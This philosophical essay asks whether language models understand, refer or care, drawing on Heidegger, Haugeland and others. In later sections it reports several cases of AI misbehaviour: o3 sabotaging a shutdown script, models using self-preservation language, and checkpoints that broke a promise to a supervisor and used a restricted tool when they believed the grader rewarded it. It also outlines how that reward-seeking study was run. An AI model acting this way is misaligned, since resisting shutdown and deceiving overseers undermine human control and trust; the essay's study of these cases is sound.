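A model's fluency is puzzling for anyone who thinks that text is only form and that meaning lies outside it. Durt and colleagues reject this division. They follow Wittgenstein in holding that we can usually explain what a word means by describing how people use it, and some of that use leaves traces in text. Suppose that we collect the words that often appear near three others:

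- hammer: nail, hit, handle, wood, heavy
- mallet: peg, hit, handle, wood, heavy
- invoice: pay, send, late, customer, total

"Hammer" and "mallet" have six different neighbouring words between them and share four, while "hammer" and "invoice" share none. Linguists suggested as early as 1965 that words closer in meaning share more neighbours. A program can therefore group hammers with mallets without encountering either object.

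Durt and colleagues compare a language to a glove. Speakers' hands have shaped it over time, and it now guides the movements of anyone who puts it on. A speaker rarely starts with a finished sentence in mind. Each word opens up some continuations and rules out others. They describe a language model as an empty glove that electronics move from inside. They also compare its output to a collage, which is new as a whole but made of old pieces. When they asked GPT-3 whether it had had any strange experiences during the Covid pandemic, it described anxiety and intrusive thoughts as a survey participant might. They conclude that convincing talk about experience doesn't require experience, because so much of what people say is conventional.

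This explains well why text contains enough for a machine to learn from, but not how a trained network works. Millière and Buckner use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for thinking that a description such as "it predicts the next token" settles which mechanisms a model has. Recombining patterns may require a network to represent what the patterns are about, as predicting Othello moves did. The empty glove is therefore best understood as a claim that the model has no experience. The GPT-3 answer supports that claim only by showing that talk isn't evidence of experience.

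Zhang's *Should We Fear Large Language Models?* (2024) gives a more favourable Heideggerian reading. Some links between words reflect how people use things, as "hammer" goes with "nail", and others reflect properties, as "hammer" goes with "heavy". Zhang compares the first kind to the ready-to-hand and the second to the present-at-hand, and concludes that a model is the digital counterpart of human verbal knowledge. Heidegger would probably object that links between words cannot capture a hammer in use, just as he argued that value-predicates could not. Zhang's comparison helps to explain why models can advise people about tools, because language reflects the network of purposes that Heidegger described.

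### Whether a model's words refer

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because meaning connects words to what speakers intend to do with them. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to imitate their messages. When one islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Language models readily answer such questions, so the argument has failed as a prediction about performance, but the octopus might still not be talking *about* bears.

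Language could plausibly give a model a way into a shared world. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because some people in his community could tell them apart. This is close to Heidegger's idea that meanings are public before they are private. In 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggested that a language model's words might refer in the same way, because they descend from ours through a continuous history of use.

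A photocopied letter has such a history too, but a photocopier doesn't refer to anything. Saul Kripke, whose theory explains reference through such histories, required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. A language model does more than a photocopier because, for example, its inner state for Texas helps determine which capital it names. It is harder to say whether it intends anything. The problem is easier for a model that controls a robot, because it uses the word "cup" in connection with cups that its camera detects and its gripper lifts, and not only with other text.

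In *What are large language models doing?*, the philosopher Keith Frankish (2024) adopts Dennett's view that a system has a belief if treating it as having that belief reliably predicts its behaviour. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that a fan called Sally who wanted to see where her favourite author had married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks nobody could predict these answers without crediting the model with a belief about Balzac's wedding.

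Someone might say that the belief is only about the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv", not about Balzac himself. Frankish suspects that both descriptions would predict the same answers, in which case, on Dennett's view, neither is better than the other. This reply avoids the question of reference instead of answering it, and it will satisfy only people who already share that view of belief.

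Frankish denies, however, that models want to tell us anything. People talk to inform, warn or persuade, and he traces these desires to our needs as living, social beings. A model has no such needs, so he describes it as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that it has many beliefs but only one desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must give an informative, truthful, relevant and clear reply. On this view, a model names Berdychiv because that is a good move in the game, much as a chess computer moves a bishop.

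His argument is less convincing for newer systems. He says that we credit people with more desires because their talk is connected to a great deal of other behaviour. A model repairing a program acts as well as talks, and we can predict its next step more easily by assuming it wants the tests to pass than by assuming it wants to chat well. On his account, a lack of biological needs does not rule out such a desire either, since he accepts that a chess computer can want to play chess. By his standard, some models now have more goals than he attributed to them. This leaves open whether anything is at stake for them in reaching those goals.

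### Invented facts

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as truths. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One had the wrong title and date, another apparently didn't exist, and two were altered titles of books by other people. Collins attributes such inventions to the models' lack of early socialisation. Durt and colleagues attribute them to recombination, which can produce falsehoods as easily as new truths.

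Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, explain hallucination in fully Heideggerian terms. They say that attention relates words only to other words, in imitation of the relations that make up a world. Human understanding, in their view, also involves moods, care and a sense of time, which rule out many continuations from the start. Without these, a model may explain what Aristotle learned from Galileo, who was born about 1,900 years later. They argue that a transformer also can't decline to answer, because it has to keep producing text. They conclude that invented facts are a permanent limit of the design, and that added tools and further training only hide it. They predict that errors will cluster where a task depends on one of the structures Heidegger described.

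Their evidence is seven answers from GPT-4, one for each structure. Some are plainly wrong, such as the claim that Marie Curie discovered nuclear fission in 1950. Others are hardly errors. Asked to continue a sentence about John meeting Sarah at a station, the model had him give her an assignment she had requested by email. They call this socially inappropriate, but students do such things. They also gave 12 models statements about being shut down, and 10 of them used more language of self-preservation when a fictional history of reasoning came first. This experiment concerns how models talk about themselves and doesn't test where false facts come from.

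A more ordinary explanation is that some facts are rare and that training rewards guessing. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, set it out in 2025. Nothing about a person's name reveals her birthday, so a model can't work out a birthday that appears only once in its training text. Tests then make matters worse. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average, so guessing never does worse than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, the average becomes

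*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

OpenAI's figures for two of its models on a test of short factual questions support this. One model declined to answer 1 percent of the questions, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. The other declined 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong, so it made about a third as many errors with nearly as many correct answers. These results are very hard to reconcile with the claim that the design forces models to answer, since a model can produce "I don't know" as easily as any other text.

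There is also evidence from inside a model. The Anthropic researchers who found the activity for "Texas" in Claude 3.5 Haiku also found activity that makes the model decline questions about people by default. Activity for a familiar name switches this off, so the model may invent facts when it recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. The space of meanings is also less flat than Ackermann and Emanuilov suppose, because probes can read the dates of historical events from a model's activity.

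Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that current models are less likely to confuse Aristotle's dates with Galileo's, and credit this to checks added on top of the design. But if every success is treated as hiding the underlying problem, no improvement could count against their theory. Their prediction about clusters is much better because it could turn out false. To test it, someone would have to compare error rates on questions that depend on a sense of time or mood with error rates on questions about equally rare facts. If the errors depended only on rarity, Heidegger's structures would add nothing to the explanation.

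Having a world wouldn't supply the titles missing from Collins's list. Most people couldn't name six of his books either, but they would know it. Training can teach a model to say more often that it doesn't know, without giving it anything like a childhood.

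## Care and having something at stake

Training can make a language model state fewer falsehoods, but that doesn't settle whether the model cares about getting things wrong. Haugeland thought caring was the deepest difference between people and machines. In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". His argument, which develops Heidegger's idea of care, supports the constitutive claim better than the arguments about bodies and language do, because a machine might lack care however well it performed.

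### What Heidegger means by care

Care (*Sorge*), in Heidegger's sense, is the structure by which a person's own existence is at issue for them, so that things matter. The term does not refer to tenderness or worry. Someone who is bored with her job and neglects her friends still has care in this sense, because the life she is living is her own and she could live it differently.

Heidegger says a carpenter does each job for the sake of being a carpenter. She doesn't stop being one when she finishes a roof, and every job affects whether she is a carpenter and what kind she is. She can also fail at being one while in perfect health, for instance if she no longer sees the point of making roofs.

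In *Haugeland's understanding* (*Continental Philosophy Review*), Lemelin (2025) explains that care has three parts, which roughly correspond to the future, the past and the present. The carpenter is ahead of herself, since she acts in light of what she might become. She is already in a world she didn't choose, with its language, tools and ways of building. And she is absorbed in what she is doing now, mostly doing it the way one does it. Heidegger thinks none of these can exist without the others. The loose nail stands out because she is working towards a sound roof, has learned what loose nails do and is hammering now.

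Care seems to explain relevance, because if nothing mattered to the carpenter, no fact about the nail would be more important than any other. But a transformer's attention picks out many of the relevant facts by calculation, so care can't be the only way to find them. A Heideggerian can still say that the facts are relevant *to* the carpenter, whereas the network only processes what is relevant to us.

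### The rat and the raincoat

Haugeland argues that nobody can understand a piece of language without relating it to some larger whole. He describes four ways this is true and calls them holisms.

Making sense of a move or a sentence can depend on its context in at least three ways. The first concerns rules. A machine's output counts as a queen move only if its other outputs make sense as moves in the same game. The second concerns common sense. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", a reader who knows what people do with wet raincoats won't think that "it" is the bathtub. The third concerns the situation. In one story, Khoja sees the moon in a well and tries to pull it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock, then comes loose, and he falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. The story makes sense only to a reader who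 keeps Khoja's mistaken plan in mind.

Haugeland calls the last kind existential holism. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, retells his main example, in which a friend's pet rat was frightened by a dog and ran up her trouser leg. Afraid of crushing it, she "very sheepishly" let down her jeans in public and pulled it out. German has several words for "sheepish", some meaning simple or stupid and others meaning bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator must appreciate her embarrassment to choose the right one, and that only a being with a sense of itself, which can be "awkwardly compromised", knows what embarrassment is.

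This was wrong as a prediction about translation. Current language models easily choose a word for "bashful" here and can explain why the story is funny. Lemelin grants that models now seem to meet Haugeland's conditions about rules, common sense and situations, and reports that ChatGPT explained the raincoat sentence correctly. But Haugeland also wrote that only a being that cares about who it is can read at all, and no translation could refute that claim. On this view, a model that chose the right word would still not have read the story.

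### Being answerable to standards

Haugeland's later work contains a better argument, which he summarised in a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. Its steps are roughly these:

1. To understand something is to hold oneself to standards for getting it right.
2. Standards bind only someone who is committed to them.
3. Someone is committed only if failure can cost them something.
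4. Nothing can cost a computer anything, because computers don't give a damn.
5. So computers don't understand.

The argument begins with intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things. Haugeland held that a thought can be about something only if it can be right or wrong about it, and only if the thing itself determines which. A map of Manhattan can be wrong, but its meaning comes from the people who make and use it. Haugeland called such meaning derivative and asked how anything could have meaning of its own.

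Haugeland's main example is science. Scientific theories, unlike astrology, rule out some of the results that skilled experimenters might find, so a theory can conflict with an experiment. Haugeland concluded that someone who "didn't give a damn" about such conflicts couldn't be a scientist, because the conflicts would have no force for them. He also thought that at least some scientists must be ready to give up their whole theory if it keeps failing. Lemelin quotes his question about what they would lose: "Who, after all, are you, professionally, if your professional specialty dies?" Haugeland read Heidegger's account of death in the same way, taking death to be the collapse of a way of living and making sense of things, which may happen long before a person's heart stops.

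The opening step is plausible as a claim about understanding but less plausible as a claim about aboutness. An ant on stilts misjudges the distance to its nest, though it holds itself to no standard. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan say that evolution supplies the standard, because the ant's inner state is wrong when it fails to do what natural selection preserved it for. Training could give a network standards in the same way. Haugeland could reply that the ant doesn't recognise its mistake *as* a mistake. That is a good reason to deny that ants understand distances, but a poor reason to deny that they represent them.

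The step about commitment also needs qualifying, because a standard can apply without it. A speed limit binds drivers who don't care about it, and the rules of arithmetic apply to a pocket calculator. Haugeland must mean that a standard is *one's own* only if one is committed to it. This seems right, and it explains why a calculator that shows the wrong sum fails to meet our standard and not one of its own.

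The weakest step is the claim that commitment requires having something to lose. A retired mathematician who solves puzzles for pleasure and tells nobody the results loses neither money nor reputation when she makes a mistake. If being wrong counts as a loss simply because she wanted to be right, this step adds nothing to the one about commitment. Otherwise, she is a counterexample. Haugeland's example of a scientist with a career to lose suggests that commitment requires danger, but it may require only wanting to get things right. In that case, the question is whether a machine could want this, and it wouldn't need to be able to suffer or die to do so.

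Haugeland's evidence that computers can't be committed is also doubtful. He told Pagondiotis that people can choose whether to follow a rule, but a machine can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. He thought it "absurd, and even vile" to say that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is only obeying a higher-priority rule. Yet he had just rejected a similar argument from the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined following English instructions for answering messages in Chinese, a language he didn't know, and concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either. Haugeland replied that nobody had supposed the part that follows the instructions would understand, since the claim was about the whole system. By the same reasoning, a processor's inability to refuse an instruction doesn't show that the whole system can't refuse anything, just as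 the inability of nerve cells to disobey chemistry doesn't show that a person can't.

Language models refuse some requests, even when the person in charge of the task insists. They learned to do so in training, but people also get much of their conscience from their upbringing. This doesn't settle whether a model stands by its refusals, as Haugeland thought a responsible person must. In 1979 he was more cautious and said only that machines lacked a personality "at present". An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) uses his work and Heidegger's to argue instead that, with enough time, we might make computers give a damn.

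### Whether understanding can be added on

One natural reading of Haugeland is that a machine which handles rules, common sense and situations needs only one more component, such as a sense of self. Lemelin calls such views additive, and applies the word both to engineers who expect more data or larger networks to bring understanding and to critics who think a machine otherwise like us is missing one special ingredient.

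Lemelin defends what he calls a transformative view, borrowing the distinction from the philosopher Matthew Boyle. Boyle argues that being rational changes what perceiving is, so human perception isn't animal perception with reason added. Lemelin says that caring similarly changes every ability a reader has. On his view, a person and a model that parse the same sentence are exercising different abilities with similar results, rather than one ability in two ways, as a bird and an aeroplane do when they fly. He also links Haugeland's first three holisms with the parts of care, pairing fixed rules with the present, inherited common sense with the past, and anticipating a plot with the future. In a person these belong together from the start, so a machine couldn't acquire understanding by passing a test for each one in turn.

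This avoids an obvious objection to Haugeland, that machines keep passing the tests his successors set, but it also makes the view harder to support. Boyle can point to something that rational creatures do and other animals apparently don't, such as asking whether what they have seen is a good reason to believe it. Lemelin grants that there may be no such difference between people's writing and a model's. He mentions models' "demonstrated indifference" to what is at stake in a conversation, citing a lawsuit in which a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. If the indifference is a matter of how a model responds to someone in danger, developers can test for it and train against it, and people sometimes respond badly too. If a model would be indifferent however well it responded, the case is not evidence of its indifference.

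*Haugeland's understanding* shows that its opponents need an argument too. Two systems can produce the same sentences in very different ways, and nothing guarantees that both understand them. But defenders of the transformative view have to explain why care is the difference that matters, which brings us back to Haugeland's steps.

### Keeping oneself going

A different answer comes from biology. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke (2009) argue that things matter to a living creature because it has to act to go on existing. They take the idea from Hans Jonas, a philosopher who had studied with Heidegger. Jonas compared an animal with a self-steering torpedo. Both sense, move and correct their course, but the torpedo exists whether or not it is running, while an animal stops existing when its metabolism stops. Jonas therefore said that an animal is "concerned in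 existing".

Froese and Ziemke use this idea against robots with built-in motives. One researcher had given a robot two extra inputs, meant to represent hunger and thirst, that affected its behavior. Froese and Ziemke object that the designer decided what these inputs meant, and that the robot continued to exist whatever their values. They object in the same way to any "value system" that an engineer adds to a robot. Such a system changes how the robot's sensors affect its motors, but it doesn't make anything good or bad for the robot. Their objection applies Heidegger's argument about value-predicates to signals instead of facts.

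Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, explain two principles that have been proposed for building agents to which things would matter, autonomy and adaptivity. A system is autonomous if its processes, like those of a living cell, together keep producing the whole and would break down without each other. It is adaptive if it regulates its dealings with its surroundings to stay away from conditions that would destroy it. The standard example is a bacterium that swims towards food and away from poisons. An adaptive system responds to how its state is changing as well as to the state itself. A cell with 60 units of stored energy that is losing 10 a minute will be empty in 6 minutes, while one with 40 units that is losing 1 a minute has 40 minutes left. An adaptive cell would respond more urgently in the first case, although it has more energy.

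This proposal improves on Dreyfus's demand for a detailed model of a human body. If even a bacterium has a point of view, engineers need only find out what gives it one. But machines that produce themselves have proved difficult to build, so some researchers have looked for an easier route. Kiverstein and colleagues discuss patterns of behaviour that sustain themselves, roughly as a habit lasts only because a person keeps acting on it. A robot with enough such patterns might have an identity to preserve without any metabolism.

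Neither principle explains why staying in existence should make anything matter. Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that their claim doesn't follow with strict logical necessity, and ask readers to judge it by how well the resulting theory hangs together. The theory fits hunger and pain well but much of human life badly. A hunger striker, for example, acts against her own metabolism for something that matters to her more. Kiverstein and colleagues accept that people are concerned with far more than survival. If so, survival doesn't explain what a promise means to someone who would die to keep it, and Haugeland's account does better.

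Suppose also that two identical copies of a program answer questions about carpentry. One runs on a free computer, while the other must earn the rent for its computer and will be deleted by its owner if it can't pay. It is hard to believe that only the second understands hammers. Froese and Ziemke would object that the owner imposed the threat and that the program doesn't produce its own parts. But it is no easier to see how producing its own parts would help the program understand a question about hammers.

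Some models already act as though they wanted to keep running. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down partway through a series of tasks. The simplest explanation is that training had rewarded finishing tasks, and a model that is off can't finish them. The model's existence would then be a means to finishing tasks, whereas for an animal, as Jonas describes it, existing is itself the goal.

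### Whether networks seek anything

Reinforcement learning suggests an obvious reply to both arguments. A network trained on rewards can do better or worse, so perhaps reward gives it something at stake. Dreyfus raised an objection in 2007 when he said that a network, unlike an animal, "is not seeking anything".

The mathematics of reinforcement learning partly supports him. In its simplest form, training changes each weight *w* after an action according to the rule

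*w*(new) = *w*(old) + *η* × *r* × ∂log *p*/∂*w*

where *r* is the reward, *p* is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, and *η* sets the step size. Suppose that a robot chooses between two hammers, and that a single weight gives the chance of choosing the heavy one as 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*w*). With *w* = 0, the chance is 50 percent. The robot chooses the heavy hammer and earns a reward of 1. Here ∂log *p*/∂*w* equals 1 − *p*, so with *η* = 1 the weight rises to 0.5 and the chance to 62 percent. If the reward had been 0, nothing would have changed.

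The reward appears only in the rule that alters the network, so the robot need not sense it or have any idea that rewards exist. Reward in this role is more like a breeder's decision about which dogs to keep than like food to a hungry dog. A network could therefore train on millions of rewards without seeking any of them, though it might seek something else, or form an idea of the reward and pursue that.

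Philosophers disagree about whether language models have goals. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that they do. They start from ordinary descriptions, such as that a model answered a question or suggested a plan, and argue that answering implies knowing and acting implies intending. When others object that models lack something, such as motives of their own, Cappelen and Dever reply that models have it or that a mind doesn't need it. Critics dispute the ordinary descriptions, since we also say that a cash machine refused a card without meaning that it has intentions.

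Goldstein and Levinstein think a mind needs stable dispositions to act as well as representations, and that the evidence about models' dispositions, some of it from economic games, is promising but inconclusive. Requiring stability is reasonable, because models' choices can change with the wording of a prompt, and a goal that disappears when somebody rephrases the question hardly counts as a goal.

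*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) comes closer to testing Dreyfus's objection. The researchers studied versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its answers, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a model that pursues its grader's approval behaves like one that pursues its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

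The researchers therefore further trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things. In one copy's texts, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted tasks finished at any cost. In the other's, it was the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could then complete its task only by using it. A model from late in the run broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a model from earlier in the run, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

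A single copy would have proved little. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, explain that a model might take up whatever its grader rewards because it assumes that users want the same thing. With two copies they could subtract one rate from the other:

gap = rate when the grader favours the behaviour − rate when the grader opposes it

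The gap in broken promises grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. The gap on neutral matters of programming style also tended to grow, while the models' preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. Some of the models' written reasoning is consistent with this. When a user asked for a random odd number and a stray note indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

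These models were plainly seeking something, because their behavior depended on a belief about the grader and changed when the researchers changed that belief. This doesn't show that Dreyfus was wrong about the networks of 2007, but the objection that networks seek nothing no longer holds for networks in general.

The result is more awkward for people who think such a goal amounts to care. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property a model has on a certain range of inputs, and expect that the same model might follow other habits in ordinary conversation. Haugeland's reader, by contrast, cares about who she is as an "enduring whole". Højmark and colleagues' definition also leaves open whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

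The late model kept its promise mainly when it thought doing so earned approval, so it did not hold itself to a standard of honesty, as Haugeland would expect. An employee who tells the truth only when her manager might check isn't committed to honesty either, but she must understand what a promise is to work out when to break one. So a lack of commitment to a standard doesn't prove a lack of understanding, at least in someone who is committed to other things.

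### Uncertainty and ambiguity

Shakeri thinks the absence of care also explains how machines fail. On this view, current AI can handle uncertainty but not ambiguity. Uncertainty can be expressed as probabilities, as when a model gives one interpretation 60 percent and another 40. Ambiguity calls for judgment by someone with something at stake. That person may have to commit to one of several options that can't be measured on one scale, or may realise that she shouldn't be optimising anything.

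One of his illustrations concerns networks that train to reduce the square of their error. Suppose that half the drivers in the training data steer 30 degrees left around an obstacle and the other half steer 30 degrees right. If the network predicts the angle *g*, its average squared error is

½(*g* − 30)² + ½(*g* + 30)² = *g*² + 900

which is smallest when *g* = 0. The network learns to drive straight into the obstacle, which no driver did. Shakeri accepts that engineers have a remedy, since a network can predict several possible outcomes with a probability for each. A language model already does this with its next word, so it doesn't average "left" and "right".

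Shakeri's stronger examples are systems that did what their designers asked, with harmful results. A programme that decides who gets medical treatment may save money by turning away expensive patients. A recommendation system that maximises attention may spread outrage. He says that neither can step back and ask whether it should be optimising at all, because it has no care. He presents this as an account of what sort of thing the system is, not as an alternative to ordinary causal explanations.

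The ordinary explanation is still enough for these cases. The treatment programme, unlike a language model, had no information about what patients are owed and no way to object. If someone asks for a formula that ranks patients by cost, a current model may well object that the ranking is unfair, even though nobody told it to look for that problem. A model can also miss the problem, as can a hospital manager. Shakeri concedes that people and institutions are often trapped in the same way, but says the difference is that a person can feel anxious about it. If the claim is only that a machine feels no anxiety, it no longer implies that the machine will fail to object.

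"Ambiguity" therefore has two meanings here. If it means having several interpretations, models handle it well, as Lemelin points out about sentences like the one with the raincoat. If it means a situation that only a being with something at stake can resolve, machines without stakes fail by definition. Shakeri's claim would be worth testing if he named a kind of decision, such as a choice between two duties, that he expects models to keep making badly no matter how much they are trained.

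He also argues that an agent trained by reinforcement has "infinite lives" and so calculates without urgency. In his view, the discount factor *γ* only keeps the sums finite and has nothing to do with mortality. But a constant risk of destruction would produce the same sums. With *γ* = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of its value. An agent that did not discount but ran a 1 percent risk of destruction at every step would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving to collect the reward, so it should plan identically. Mortality can therefore affect an agent's choices without mattering to the agent, and those choices can't prove that it faces death as Heidegger thought people do.

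Shakeri considers the objection that brains may also work by reducing prediction error. He replies that a zebra does this as part of a life it can lose, while a network has nothing beyond its loss function. He concludes, "Unless a model can rot, it cannot care." Being able to rot is clearly not sufficient for caring, since apples rot, and it is not obviously necessary if Haugeland is right that the death that matters to understanding is the loss of a way of life.

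His practical advice is easier to accept. He wants a person to make any decision with irreversible consequences, because only someone who can suffer from a mistake can be responsible for it. Surgeons don't usually suffer their patients' injuries, but they can feel remorse and lose their licences, and patients have good reason to want a surgeon who can. This argument is about accountability, and it would hold even if a machine understood surgery better than anyone.

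Shakeri combines these claims with Heidegger's later complaint that modern technology leads people to treat everything as a resource. That complaint is not about minds, and it applies to a dam on the Rhine as much as to a computer.

### Care, intelligence and animals

Some evidence suggests that people need something like care to think well. Shakeri mentions patients with damage to the front of the brain who deliberate without end because no option matters to them more than another. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described such a patient, whom he called Elliot. After an operation for a brain tumour, Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he felt little and made a series of disastrous decisions. Feeling seems to help people stop thinking and choose, which Fodor said Hamlet couldn't do.

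In a machine, something other than emotion can do this job. AlphaZero uses its estimate of who is winning to choose which lines of play to drop, and it isn't upset when it loses. Shakeri agrees that a learned value can reproduce the *function* of emotion, though not its substance. So Elliot's case shows how human intelligence works, but not that every intelligence must work that way.

Animals raise a different difficulty. In lectures of 1929–30, Heidegger said that a stone has no world, that an animal is "poor in world" and that human beings form worlds. Haugeland told Pagondiotis that the kind of intentionality he had in mind was, so far as we know, found only in humans. It requires readiness to abandon a theory, which dogs lack. By this standard, a dog that digs where it buried a bone has no thought of its own about the bone, and a machine that fails the standard is in the same position.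 Froese and Ziemke's account sets a lower standard, which both dogs and bacteria meet.

The two accounts agree about computers but disagree about almost every living thing. Haugeland's standard is so high that something could fail it and still have a good deal of ordinary understanding. Froese and Ziemke's is low enough for a bacterium to meet. A bacterium's survival is at stake in what it does, but it understands at most that sugar is good. Understanding must therefore take more than concern, and Froese and Ziemke would need to show that this further thing can't exist without concern.

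Small children are the hardest case for Haugeland. A two-year-old who knows that the hammer is in the drawer hasn't committed to any standard of evidence and has no profession to lose. He could say that she is growing into a life in which such things will matter to her, and that we already treat her as taking part in it. That may justify treating her differently from a machine, but it doesn't explain how she can already know where the hammer is.
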